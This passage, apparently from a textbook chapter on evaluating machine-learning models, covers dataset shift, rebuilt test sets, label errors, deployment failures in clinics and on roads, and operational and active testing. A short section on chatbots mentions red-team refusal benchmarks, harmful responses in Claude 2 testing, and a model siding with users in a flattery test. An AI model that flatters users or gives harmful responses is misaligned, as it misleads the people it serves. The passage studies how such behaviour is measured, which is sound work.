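A random split gives the test set the same omissions as the training set. Mani and colleagues statistically compared the training and test sets of several datasets and found that they overlapped heavily in every class of CIFAR-10 and the house-number dataset SVHN. SVHN's makers had annotated all their pictures together before splitting them at random. Mani and colleagues treated a close match as a sign of a good test set, but a tester who wants to find out what the collection lacks needs pictures from another source.

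### Training on one dataset and testing on another

The easiest way to get different pictures is to use another dataset. To check whether datasets differ enough for a program to tell them apart, Torralba and Efros first trained a simple classifier to guess which of 12 datasets a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. Even with pictures cropped to show only a car, it picked the right dataset out of five 61% of the time. ImageNet had many racing cars, for example, and Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side.

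They then trained programs on each of six datasets to recognise cars and people, and tested each program on all six. They scored the programs by *average precision*, which is 100% if a program ranks every picture with the object above every picture without it.

| Task | Tested on the same dataset | Tested on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Find pictures with a car | 53.4% | 27.5% |
| Locate the car | 72.4% | 44.8% |
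| Find pictures with a person | 43.7% | 23.4% |
| Locate the person | 71.1% | 45.6% |

Caltech-101 is an extreme case, with a score of 96.9% for finding cars in its own pictures and 26.7% in those of the other datasets. It doesn't explain the overall drop, because the average score on that task still falls from 44.6% to 24.7% without it.

The datasets also differ in difficulty, which can hide or reverse a drop in score. The program trained on ImageNet to detect people scored 20.7% on ImageNet and 76.7% on Caltech-101. So a high score on a second dataset may only mean that it is easier.

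Torralba and Efros also tested the pictures that datasets use as examples of "not a car". They kept each dataset's own cars in the test but took the other pictures from all six datasets. The score for locating cars fell from 67.6% to 53.8% on one dataset, fell by 16% and 18% of its value on two others, and didn't fall on ImageNet. The three programs whose scores fell had learned to distinguish cars from the other things in their own dataset, which is easier than distinguishing cars from everything else.

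These programs were not neural networks and learned from at most 500 pictures containing the object, so the size of the drops doesn't carry over to later models. Drops were to be expected because some of the datasets' makers wanted street scenes and others wanted single objects.

### Rebuilding a test set by its original recipe

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to remove those differences by making new test sets in the same way as the old ones. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new pictures from the same larger collection, and two graduate students took the role of the original annotators. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 pictures uploaded to Flickr in a similar period. At least ten workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged each picture in grids of 48, as in the original.

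Every model did worse on the new pictures. These are four of them:

| Dataset | Model | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | a VGG network | 93.0% | 84.9% |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (2018) | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% |

The best CIFAR-10 model lost only 2.9 points, but its share of errors almost tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%.

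Recht and colleagues split the difference between the two error rates into three parts. Write L for an error rate, S and S′ for the old and new test sets, and D and D′ for the populations of pictures that they come from:

$$L_S-L_{S'}=(L_S-L_D)+(L_D-L_{D'})+(L_{D'}-L_{S'})$$

The first part of the drop is large if researchers have spent years adjusting their models to one test set, so that high scores partly reflect its particular pictures. The second part is a real difference between the populations. The third is chance in drawing the new sample, which with 10,000 pictures accounts for about one point at most, too little to explain the drop.

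If years of adjustment were the cause, one would expect recent models to have gained less on the new pictures than on the old. Recht and colleagues found the reverse. Across their models, with accuracy in percent, the best-fitting lines were

$$\text{CIFAR-10: } a_{\text{new}}=1.69\,a_{\text{old}}-72.7\qquad \text{ImageNet: } a_{\text{new}}=1.11\,a_{\text{old}}-20.2$$

so each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test set went with 1.69 points on the new one. They concluded that the populations differed, despite their efforts. They also accept that adjustment could have cost every model about the same amount, which wouldn't show in the slope.

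They traced the difference to step 4. An image's *selection frequency* is the share of annotators who select it as an example of its class. From one pool of Flickr pictures, Recht and colleagues built three ImageNet test sets and removed wrongly labelled images from each by hand:

| How they chose ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies in the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
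| Any with at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest | 93% | +2.1 points |

Choosing clearer pictures for a dataset can raise accuracy by 14 points. Almost all the neural networks in the study had accuracies within a range of about 14 points, so the choice of pictures affected accuracy as much as several years of improvements in models.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) attributes part of the main drop to an error in the method. Ten annotators give only a rough estimate of an image's selection frequency. Suppose 90% of people would select a clear picture and 60% would select an unclear one. Clear pictures make up 90% of ImageNet, which annotators have already filtered, but only 30% of the raw Flickr pool. A picture that eight of the ten annotators selected then has a 94% chance of being clear if it comes from ImageNet,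 but only a 41% chance if it comes from Flickr. The true selection frequency of such pictures averages 88% in ImageNet and 72% in the Flickr pool, so matching them by the measured 80% makes the new test set harder.

Engstrom and colleagues had 40 annotators look at each picture again. On average, 85.2% of annotators judged that an original image matched its label, compared with 80.7% for a new image, although Recht and colleagues had measured a slightly higher rate for the new images. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. Faithfully repeating the collection procedure therefore probably lowers a model's accuracy by much less than 11.7 points.

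That correction matters for judging whether ImageNet models work on new images selected the way ImageNet's were. For deployment, the 14-point range matters more, because no annotators remove the unclear pictures that users send. People can often classify these pictures correctly. Recht and colleagues found that human accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about the same on the old images as on the new ones that were hardest for the models.

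### Photographs taken to order

Barbu and colleagues avoided steps 2 and 3 altogether by asking 5,982 Mechanical Turk workers to photograph objects in their own homes. Instructions on the worker's phone named the object, one of four rooms to put it in, one of 50 ways to turn it and one of three viewpoints. Workers saw almost no example pictures, so that they wouldn't look for a typical teapot. They sent in 95,824 photographs, of which 50,000 passed the checks. (Of those collected, 23% were photographs of a screen, from people who didn't have the object.)

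ObjectNet has 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On these shared classes, six ImageNet classifiers from 2012 to 2018 were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. One of them, ResNet-152, got 29% right. In a preliminary test, seven people got about 95%.

Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop to the rooms, rotations and viewpoints. They report that accuracy differs between the best and worst conditions by 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for viewpoints, and that keeping only the better conditions restores most of the lost accuracy. But they sorted the conditions from best to worst within each class before averaging, which produces a gap even if conditions make no difference. A class has about 160 pictures, or 40 per room. At an accuracy of 29%, chance alone would produce a gap of about 15 points between the best and worst room, as large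 as the reported one. The sorting doesn't affect the total drop, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it each condition causes.

ObjectNet's creators also tested whether its pictures were merely unfamiliar to the model, by retraining the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of them. Accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight pictures per class and to 50% with 64. On 11 other datasets, eight pictures per class typically added 37 points. This suggests that ObjectNet differs from ImageNet in more than style, although retraining all the layers would have been a better test.

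The 29% isn't an estimate of accuracy in use either. Most people's teapots stand upright, whereas ObjectNet shows them at every angle. But its objects are also mostly centred, seldom hidden, and all small enough to move around a house. A household robot might do better or worse than 29%, depending on what it sees.

### Other hospitals, cameras and regions

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) took distribution shifts from real applications. They assembled ten datasets with specialists in each field and recorded where every example came from, which they call its *domain*. In one dataset, a model learns to find tumours in tissue samples from some hospitals and is tested on samples from another, which stains and scans its slides differently. In another, a model learns to identify animals in pictures from automatic cameras and is tested on pictures from new locations, where the backgrounds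 and lighting differ.

They describe the training data as a mixture of domains, where domain d has the distribution P_d and the share q_d:

$$P^{\text{train}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{train}}\,P_d$$

In a *subpopulation shift*, only the proportions of the groups in the data change, so a tester can correct the measured accuracy by reweighting the groups. Koh and colleagues use the term *domain generalization* when the new data come from a group that was absent from the old data, such as a new hospital. The tester then has no results from that group to reweight.

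Their satellite dataset combines the two. The model has to identify how land is used from a picture. It learns from pictures taken in earlier years and is tested on later ones from the same regions. One model was right on 55.3% of the pictures from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. A user who works only in Africa could not see this difference in an average over all regions. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the deployment distribution defines the population that a claim about a system covers.

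Koh and colleagues included only datasets on which accuracy fell substantially. They left out others they had examined where it didn't, including one for recognising objects on the road in different places and one for judging the sentiment of product reviews over time. Their collection is therefore good evidence that a change of hospital or camera can reduce accuracy a lot, but it provides no evidence of how often this happens.

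Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise and fog, often carried over little or not at all to real changes. Altering photographs is cheaper than collecting new ones, but it is therefore not a reliable substitute. For the same reason, when a model passes tests with generated fog and rain, as in *DeepTest*, a developer can draw only limited conclusions about how it will handle real changes.

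All these drops were measured on models built in 2021 or earlier, many of them trained on a single dataset, so they don't show how accurate newer models trained on much larger collections are. But the old test sets still lack the same cases, so a higher score on them isn't evidence that a newer model handles those cases.

### Wrong labels and shared pictures

A test set can mismeasure accuracy even on the kind of pictures it contains, because some of its labels may be wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) checked ten popular datasets, using a program to pick out labels that were probably wrong and people to review them. On average, at least 3.3% of the test labels were wrong.

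In a test set of 10,000 pictures with 330 wrong labels, a model that is always right scores 96.7%. A model that scores 98% must have matched at least 130 of the wrong labels. A higher score near the top of the scale can therefore mean that a model has learned the annotators' mistakes.

Removing or correcting the wrong labels did not change how the models ranked, a milder result than the study's title suggests. The label errors matter more for reading 98% accuracy as a 2% failure rate than for choosing between models.

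Pictures in both the training and test sets inflate the test score because the model can memorize them. If 5% of the test pictures have a copy in the training set, and the model gets all of those and 80% of the rest right, it scores 81% instead of 80%. The inflation is larger when more pictures are shared or the model is less accurate on new ones.

Copies can also come from a different dataset. Barbu and colleagues note that researchers found ImageNet pictures in a popular dataset of 200 bird species, which put some results into question because a model trained on ImageNet may already have been trained on some of the test pictures. To make such copies easier to find, Barbu and colleagues put a red border one pixel wide around every ObjectNet picture, which testers have to remove before they run a model.

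### Rankings often survive

So far, the evidence suggests that open test sets predict accuracy in use poorly but are much better for comparing models. Models ranked in nearly the same order on both rebuilt test sets as on the originals. On ImageNet, PNASNet fell from first to third and a close rival rose from fourth to first, but AlexNet stayed 64th.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, checked how general this is with more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on new data, after stretching both scales near 0% and 100%, and fitted a straight line. R² is the share of the variation in the new accuracies that the line accounts for:

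| Training data | New data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | a rebuilt test set, CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | pictures of the same classes from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | the rebuilt test set of Recht and colleagues | 0.996 |
| Satellite pictures | later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, after pretraining on ImageNet | new cameras | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras only | new cameras | 0.536 |

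Changing a model's size, the length of its training or the amount of data moved it along the line rather than off it.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple explanation of why this might happen. Suppose every picture has a difficulty, and difficulties follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. Each model has a skill s. With Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, their assumptions give

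$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

If σ = 1 and μ rises from 0 on the old test set to 0.5 on the new one, the accuracy of a model with skill 2 falls from 92.1% to 85.6%, and that of a model with skill 3 falls from 98.3% to 96.1%. The better model stays ahead, and its accuracy falls less because the shift multiplies a smaller initial error rate.

The example also weakens one of their arguments. The two models are 6.2 points apart on the old test set and 10.6 on the new, a slope of about 1.7, close to the slope for CIFAR-10. Nobody has adjusted these imaginary models to a test set, so a harder test set alone produces a slope above 1 at high accuracies. A modest amount of adjustment could lower the slope and still leave it above 1.

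A developer also needs more than a high R². The ImageNet models in the study by Recht and colleagues ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy on the old test set, and models that far apart are easy to rank correctly. Someone choosing among the best five must rely on differences of less than a point, which can easily reverse on new data.

### When the order changes

The explanation assumes that the same pictures are difficult for all models. Suppose instead that model A is right on 96% of daytime pictures and 60% of night pictures, and model B on 94% and 80%. On a test set with 5% night pictures, A is more accurate, at 94.2% to B's 93.3%. If half of the pictures in use are taken at night, B is more accurate, at 87% to A's 78%.

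Miller and colleagues found the clearest real case of test accuracy failing to predict accuracy on new data in the tumour dataset from *WILDS*. Models with 95% accuracy on samples from the hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on samples from a new hospital. The task has only two possible answers, so 50% is no better than chance. A hospital that chose its model by test accuracy alone could have got one from either end of that range.

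The relation was also weak for some artificial changes, such as random noise added to CIFAR-10 images. In the wildlife data, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from the others. Two models with equal test scores would therefore probably differ in accuracy on new cameras if only one had been pretrained.

Models with higher accuracy on familiar data can even have lower accuracy on new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that this can happen when the training data contains both wrong labels, which the models memorise, and features that are irrelevant to the task. Popular test sets have many wrong labels, so training data probably has some too, but the strong correlations that Miller and colleagues found between the two accuracies on ordinary datasets suggest that a full reversal is unusual.

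### Models that tie on the test set

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call the problem behind the hospital example *underspecification* in their paper *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the test set but behave differently in use. Neither the training procedure nor the test then determines which of these models the developer gets.

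Torralba and Efros remark that the boats in a dataset are all on water, so a classifier could learn to detect the water instead of the boat. If no other picture in the dataset shows water, a model that recognises hulls and a model that recognises water both score 100%. A random split can't separate them, however many pictures it contains, because the dataset has no picture of a boat without water or water without a boat. The two models would give different answers on a single photograph of a boat on a trailer.

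Miller and colleagues trained each of their tumour models ten times from different random starting points and averaged the results. The wide spread at the new hospital remained, so it depends on the type of model as well as on chance in training. Strongly altering the training pictures, a common technique for making models less sensitive to detail, reduced the spread but didn't remove it.

A developer with several models that score equally well on a test set can use differential testing on unlabelled pictures from the place where one of them will be deployed, and have people label only the pictures on which the models disagree. But this won't catch a misclassified boat on a trailer if every model has learned to recognise boats by the water around them.

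## Deployed systems: failure records and tests drawn from the field

In the experiments with new photographs, researchers still decided what to photograph or which hospitals to include, whereas a deployed system has to handle whatever its users send. Most evidence about deployed systems comes from failure reports, and only a few studies measured how often a system failed.

### Clinics and hospitals

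Google developed a neural network to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in photographs of the retina. It had done about as well as specialists on previously collected photographs. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, observed its use in 11 clinics in Thailand. Only two had a screening room that the nurses could darken, and light shrinks the pupils, which spoils the photograph.

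Google had designed the system to reject photographs too poor to grade, and it rejected 21% of the 1,838 images from the first six months. The earlier tests had not included photographs taken by busy nurses in bright rooms. The accuracy figure from those tests may have been right for the photographs the system accepted, but if it graded 95% of those correctly, it would give a right answer for only about 75% of all the photographs. Rejecting an unclear picture is safer than guessing, but the patient could then need another trip to see a specialist.

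The second case isn't a neural network, but its developer had the same testing problem. Epic, whose software many American hospitals use for patient records, built a statistical model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It used about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan:

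| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of the sepsis cases in Michigan, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Epic had reported an *AUC* (the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it) of 0.76 to 0.83. In Michigan it was 0.63, and guessing would give 0.5. Epic's data lacked patients from other hospitals, which order tests and record results differently. The two evaluations also defined sepsis differently, so the change of hospital may not explain the whole drop.

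The model raised an alert, right or wrong, in 18% of stays, and the alert was wrong in 16% of all stays. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) mistakenly describes the model as "incorrectly alerting" on 18% of patients.

A newer medical study shows that the inputs missing from tests can be the users' own words. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, gave 1,298 people short medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. Given the full scenarios directly, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they normally would. Many users left out details that the models needed. This was an experiment with people acting as patients, not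 a record of a deployed service, but it tested the exchange between user and model, which medical exam questions leave out.

### Roads

In March 2018 an Uber test car, driving itself with a human operator on board, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. The system's design didn't allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. A tester who draws test conditions from such a design will leave out the same case, and a full score on those conditions won't reveal the omission.

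More recently, in October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into Waymo, whose cars carry passengers with no operator on board. One of the cars in Atlanta had stopped at first, then driven around a school bus whose stop arm was out while children were getting off. The agency noted that other such incidents were likely because Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week.

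The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars in December. The district said that cars had continued to pass its buses after an update meant to fix the problem. In January 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation.

We can't tell from these failures whether Waymo's tests lacked such scenes or included some that the cars handled correctly. A car that fails at 5% of stopped school buses has a 36% chance of passing 20 independent tests that each include one. A photograph of a bus would have been a poor test, because the car in Atlanta stopped before it drove on.

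### What a list of failures leaves out

The 19 cases in Austin don't give a failure rate either, because calculating one would require knowing how many times the cars encountered a stopped bus. With 200 encounters the rate would be 9.5%, and with 20,000 it would be about 0.1%.

Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 cases from education, software, healthcare and law in which, they argue, good results on benchmarks (standard test sets with scoring rules) hid poor results in use. They blame three problems: a measure may be used to judge something it doesn't capture, a short-term result may be taken for a lasting one, or an average may hide bad results for some group or setting.

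Some failures involve kinds of input missing from the development data. For example, a group of programs that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital or scanner an image came from, rather than the disease, and failed on images from elsewhere. Another example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. According to the press report that Mondal and Bhardwaj cite, IBM developed it with a small number of invented cases and one institution's treatment preferences, and clinicians called some of its recommendations unsafe.

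In other cases, the fault was in the test oracle, which defines the right answer, so better inputs wouldn't have helped. One health programme selected patients for extra care with software that predicted the cost of their treatment. At the same risk score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients, because cost is a poor measure of how ill a patient is. Even a test on a perfect sample of the programme's patients would have missed this if it had used cost as the right answer.

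Mondal and Bhardwaj's collection is weaker evidence than its size suggests. They give the number of cases as 28, 25 and 24 in different places, and several aren't observed deployments. In one entry, they argue from memory research that AI-written summaries "plausibly" weaken learning. Their table also says that outside validation found high or reasonable performance for the sepsis model, which contradicts their text.

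Even a flawless list could not support their claim that the gap is "systematic", because they looked for systems that had failed. The 28 failures could have come from 30 deployments or 30,000. Such a list also includes only failures that someone noticed. A hospital that relied on staff complaints would hear mostly about the 6,128 false alarms, because a missed case produces no alert to complain about. Wong and colleagues found the 1,709 missed cases by examining every stay, including those without an alert.

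### Benchmarks compared with what people ask chatbots

Chatbot providers log what users type, and some of these logs are public. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared 9,089 queries from one public log, LMSYS-Chat-1M, with AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests that developers use to check whether a model refuses.

Benchmark prompts don't resemble ordinary use. Kaur compared them with logged queries by the words they share and by lists of numbers that a neural network produces to represent their meaning. By shared words, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 for similarity to one another and 0.057 for similarity to the logged queries. By meaning, the scores were 0.19 and 0.055.

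This is to be expected of almost any collection on a single subject, since recipes also resemble one another more than they resemble a mixture of everything people ask. Interpreting the 0.057 also requires knowing how similar the logged queries are to one another. If that figure is about 0.06, benchmark prompts are about as similar to typical queries as other queries are.

A separate comparison, of the distances between whole collections, is less favourable to Kaur's point. The two benchmarks were 0.014 to 0.022 apart, depending on the measure, and the distances between the benchmarks and the logs were 0.014 to 0.020. The benchmarks therefore differ from each other about as much as from ordinary traffic, so agreement between them is poor evidence that either represents actual use.

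The main limitation, which Kaur states, is that the logs sample ordinary conversations, whereas AdvBench and HarmBench are meant to resemble requests from people trying to cause harm. The benchmarks could therefore be far from the average query but close to real attacks. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

A simpler argument does not require a similarity measure. Passing every test in English puts no upper bound on a model's failure rate when people make the same requests in Welsh, just as tests without fog put no upper bound on the failure rate in fog.

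A score can also count something other than what users receive. Kaur's example is the published report on Claude 2, an Anthropic language model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four cases in which the model produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts. But users receive individual responses, and the share of those that were harmful could be anywhere from 4 in 1,640 (0.24%) to 20 in 1,640 (1.2%), depending on how many of the five were harmful in each case.

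The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prepared for governments by a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that pre-release test results don't reliably predict how a system will behave in use.

### The same model through an API and in a chatbot

Researchers usually test a language model through its *API*, which lets a program send it text directly. But most people use the model in a chatbot, where the provider adds hidden instructions, filters and other software. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same prompts both ways to measure how much the results differ.

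They tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks, five times each, between March and May 2026. To keep other differences small, they sent each prompt to both versions within seconds, opened a new chat every time, and turned off memory. They also turned off web search where they could and told Gemini not to use it.

Scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the chatbot, and all seven systems scored higher through the API, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. Answers were also slightly more consistent through the API. Two runs on the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% in the chatbot.

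Some gaps are much larger than the averages. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower in the chatbot than through the API on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. A test of flattery gives the model two versions of a personal dispute with the roles reversed and measures how often it avoids siding with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points lower on this test in the chatbot, so a developer who tested only through the API would have seriously underestimated the chatbot's flattery.

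On new photographs, test scores predict models' rankings better than their accuracy, but the systems' rankings through the API only partly matched their rankings in the chatbot. The average rank correlation was 0.52. It was 0.96 on a benchmark where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, and 0.11 on one where all the scores were between about 92% and 96%. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant by 92.8% to 91.5% through the API but lost by 90.8% to 93.9% in the chatbot.

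Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the chatbot's behaviour through the API. Adding versions of the hidden instructions that other people had published made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the chatbot's, but the average accuracy gap barely changed, from 6.5 to 6.4 points. This average is larger than 3.4 because it ignores direction and covers five of the systems. Changing the randomness of the answers had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning affected one of the eight combinations tested.

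The cause therefore remains unknown, and the two versions may not always have been the same model. Providers don't disclose exactly which model answers in a chatbot, which Wang and colleagues name as a central limitation. The size of the gap may also depend on their choice of questions. For six of the benchmarks, they used 858 questions that other researchers had selected from 28,659 because they separate models well. Models are less likely to make mistakes on easy questions, so the gap may be smaller on the full benchmarks. The inputs were still benchmark questions, so the study shows only the effect of changing the software around the model.

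### Operational testing

The direct way to measure how well a system works in use is to have people label a random sample of its inputs, then count the system's errors. Reliability engineers call this *operational testing*. For ordinary software, they often start from an *operational profile*, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use, and choose or generate tests to match.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, apply the idea to neural networks. Their example is a hospital that wants to use a foreign company's model to judge whether tumours in MRI scans are malignant. The hospital can easily collect scans of its own patients on its own machine, but labelling a scan may take a biopsy, so it wants the best estimate of the model's accuracy from as few labels as possible.

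Let H(x) be 1 if the model is right on input x and 0 if it is wrong. With n inputs drawn at random from the field, the estimate of the accuracy θ and its variance are

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(x_i),\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}$$

For a model that is right 95% of the time, a sample of 200 gives an accuracy estimate with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. The tester doesn't need to know what makes inputs difficult or list the conditions to test. If 5% of the scans in the field come from an old machine nobody thought about, about ten of the 200 in the sample will too.

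A tester can reduce the error by dividing the field inputs into groups, sampling each group, and reweighting the results by each group's share of all inputs. Li and colleagues grouped inputs by the model's confidence. They took 20% of the sample from the 80% of inputs with the highest confidence, and the other 80% from the rest, where they expected more errors. For three digit classifiers with ordinary training, this matched the precision of random sampling with 20% to 38% as many labels. For three trained with the labels of two digits swapped, it needed about three to four times as many labels as random sampling. These models made errors with high confidence, and each high-confidence input in the sample carried a large weight in the estimate. A tester who doesn't yet know whether the model suits the field can't rely on its confidence.

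Their own method uses activations instead. It divides the output range of each neuron in the last hidden layer into 20 sections and searches for a sample whose outputs fall into those sections in the same proportions as the outputs for all the field inputs. It starts with 30 random inputs, then repeatedly draws 300 random groups of five and adds the group that gives the best match.

This resembles k-multisection coverage, but a coverage tester tries to reach every section, including those that field inputs hardly ever reach, while Li and colleagues want each section to appear as often as it does in the field. In their experiments this took about half as many labels as random sampling, with individual cases ranging from 38% to 71% as many. The method works as long as the model tends to be right or wrong together on inputs with similar activations, even if the activations don't predict errors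 exactly.

### Looking for failures without distorting the estimate

Random sampling finds few failures in an accurate model, so it gives developers little help in deciding what to fix. Oversampling inputs that the model is likely to get wrong finds more failures, but the error rate in the sample is then higher than the model's true error rate.

Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 pictures from the field. It gets 20 of the 100 blurred pictures wrong and nine of the 900 clear ones, so the true failure rate is 2.9%. If the tester makes each blurred picture nine times as likely to be drawn as a clear one, a sample of 100 will contain about 50 of each kind. On average, the model will fail on 10 of the blurred pictures and 0.5 of the clear ones, giving the sample a raw failure rate of 10.5%.

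To correct this, the tester divides each failure by the probability of drawing it. Let N be the number of field inputs, π_i the probability that a single draw picks input i, and z_i equal 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The estimated failure rate is

$$\frac{1}{nN}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{z_i}{\pi_i}$$

A blurred picture has a probability of 1/200 and a clear one 1/1,800, so the expected result is

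$$\frac{10\times 200+0.5\times 1{,}800}{100\times 1{,}000}=2.9\%$$

The tester has found more than three times as many failures as random sampling would and still gets the right answer on average. The standard error also falls, from 1.7 points to 1.4.

The correction can make the estimate less precise than random sampling when the tester guesses poorly about which inputs are likely to fail. Each failure on a blurred picture adds 0.2 points to the estimate, while each failure on a clear one adds 1.8. If the model got 27 of the clear pictures wrong instead of nine, the standard error would be 2.2 points, slightly worse than the 2.1 of random sampling. If some inputs have no chance of being drawn, the estimate leaves out their failures. A tester who samples in proportion to the model's uncertainty must therefore give even the most confident answers some chance of selection.

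Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, use DeepEST, a method that adapts its choice of test inputs to find failures. At each step, it has an 80% chance of choosing the next input based on the inputs already chosen and a suspicion score, such as low confidence or high surprise. Otherwise it draws at random, so any remaining input can be chosen. They ran it 30 times on each of five models, with 200 tests per run. In the last column, a value above 1 means that DeepEST's estimate was more precise than that of random sampling.

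| Model | Accuracy | Failures found: random | Failures found: DeepEST, confidence | Failures found: DeepEST, confidence and surprise | Relative precision of the combined version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN5, MNIST | 99.1% | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 7.9 |
| LeNet5, MNIST | 98.7% | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 16.8 |
| CN12, CIFAR-10 | 80.7% | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 2.8 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 0.5 |
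| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 70.5% | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 0.7 |

The abstract's claim of 5 to 30 times as many failures fits the digit classifiers. On the photographs, DeepEST mostly found one to three times as many, and once nearly seven. Part of the reason is that a random sample of 200 tests of the CIFAR-100 model contains 57 failures, and no method can find more than 200 failures in a sample of that size.

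*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compared eight sampling methods on 11 models. Most estimated accuracy about equally well, including plain random sampling, which also improved most steadily as the samples grew. DeepEST's estimates were usually among the least accurate this time, though it found the most failures in most comparisons. Another method sometimes gave extremely inaccurate estimates because the model had failed on inputs where its confidence was high, like the clear pictures in the example.

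Li and colleagues' method ranked third from last on CIFAR-100 when the others used surprise, so its saving of half the labels may not carry over to other models and data. With confidence as the guide, the weighted formula above found 69.8 failures on MNIST, compared with 14.6 for random sampling, and 143.6 on CIFAR-100, compared with 78.0. It did so without the large errors in the estimate.

For classifiers, confidence was a better guide to failures than surprise. With the weighted formula, using either kind of surprise found at most 26 failures on MNIST. Measuring confidence doesn't require the activations, so a black-box tester is at little disadvantage here.

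Models that predict a steering angle have no such confidence value, and surprise was useful for them. For one of these models, using surprise raised the number of errors of at least 12.5 degrees from about 18 to 33 in 200 tests. An autoencoder's reconstruction error, which is the basis of the automatic validators for generated tests, hardly helped for that model.

Recent work applies the approach to language models under the name *active testing*. Testers usually choose inputs by having a second model predict where the tested model will fail. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, found that the second model can be smaller than the tested one, and that testers can set it up with little computation by putting labelled examples in its prompt. Testers could also choose good inputs before running the tested model on them.

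*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) extends active testing to tasks in which the model writes its answer. *Neyman allocation* divides a sample between groups in proportion to each group's size times the standard deviation of its results. For the 1,000 pictures, this gives a sample of 31 blurred and 69 clear ones. It reduces the standard error to 1.3 points, slightly better than taking 50 of each, but finds about seven failures rather than 10.5. The tester doesn't know the standard deviations beforehand, so the method approximates them. On several benchmarks, it beat random sampling and came close to the result with the true standard deviations.

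### Why operational testing is rarely simple

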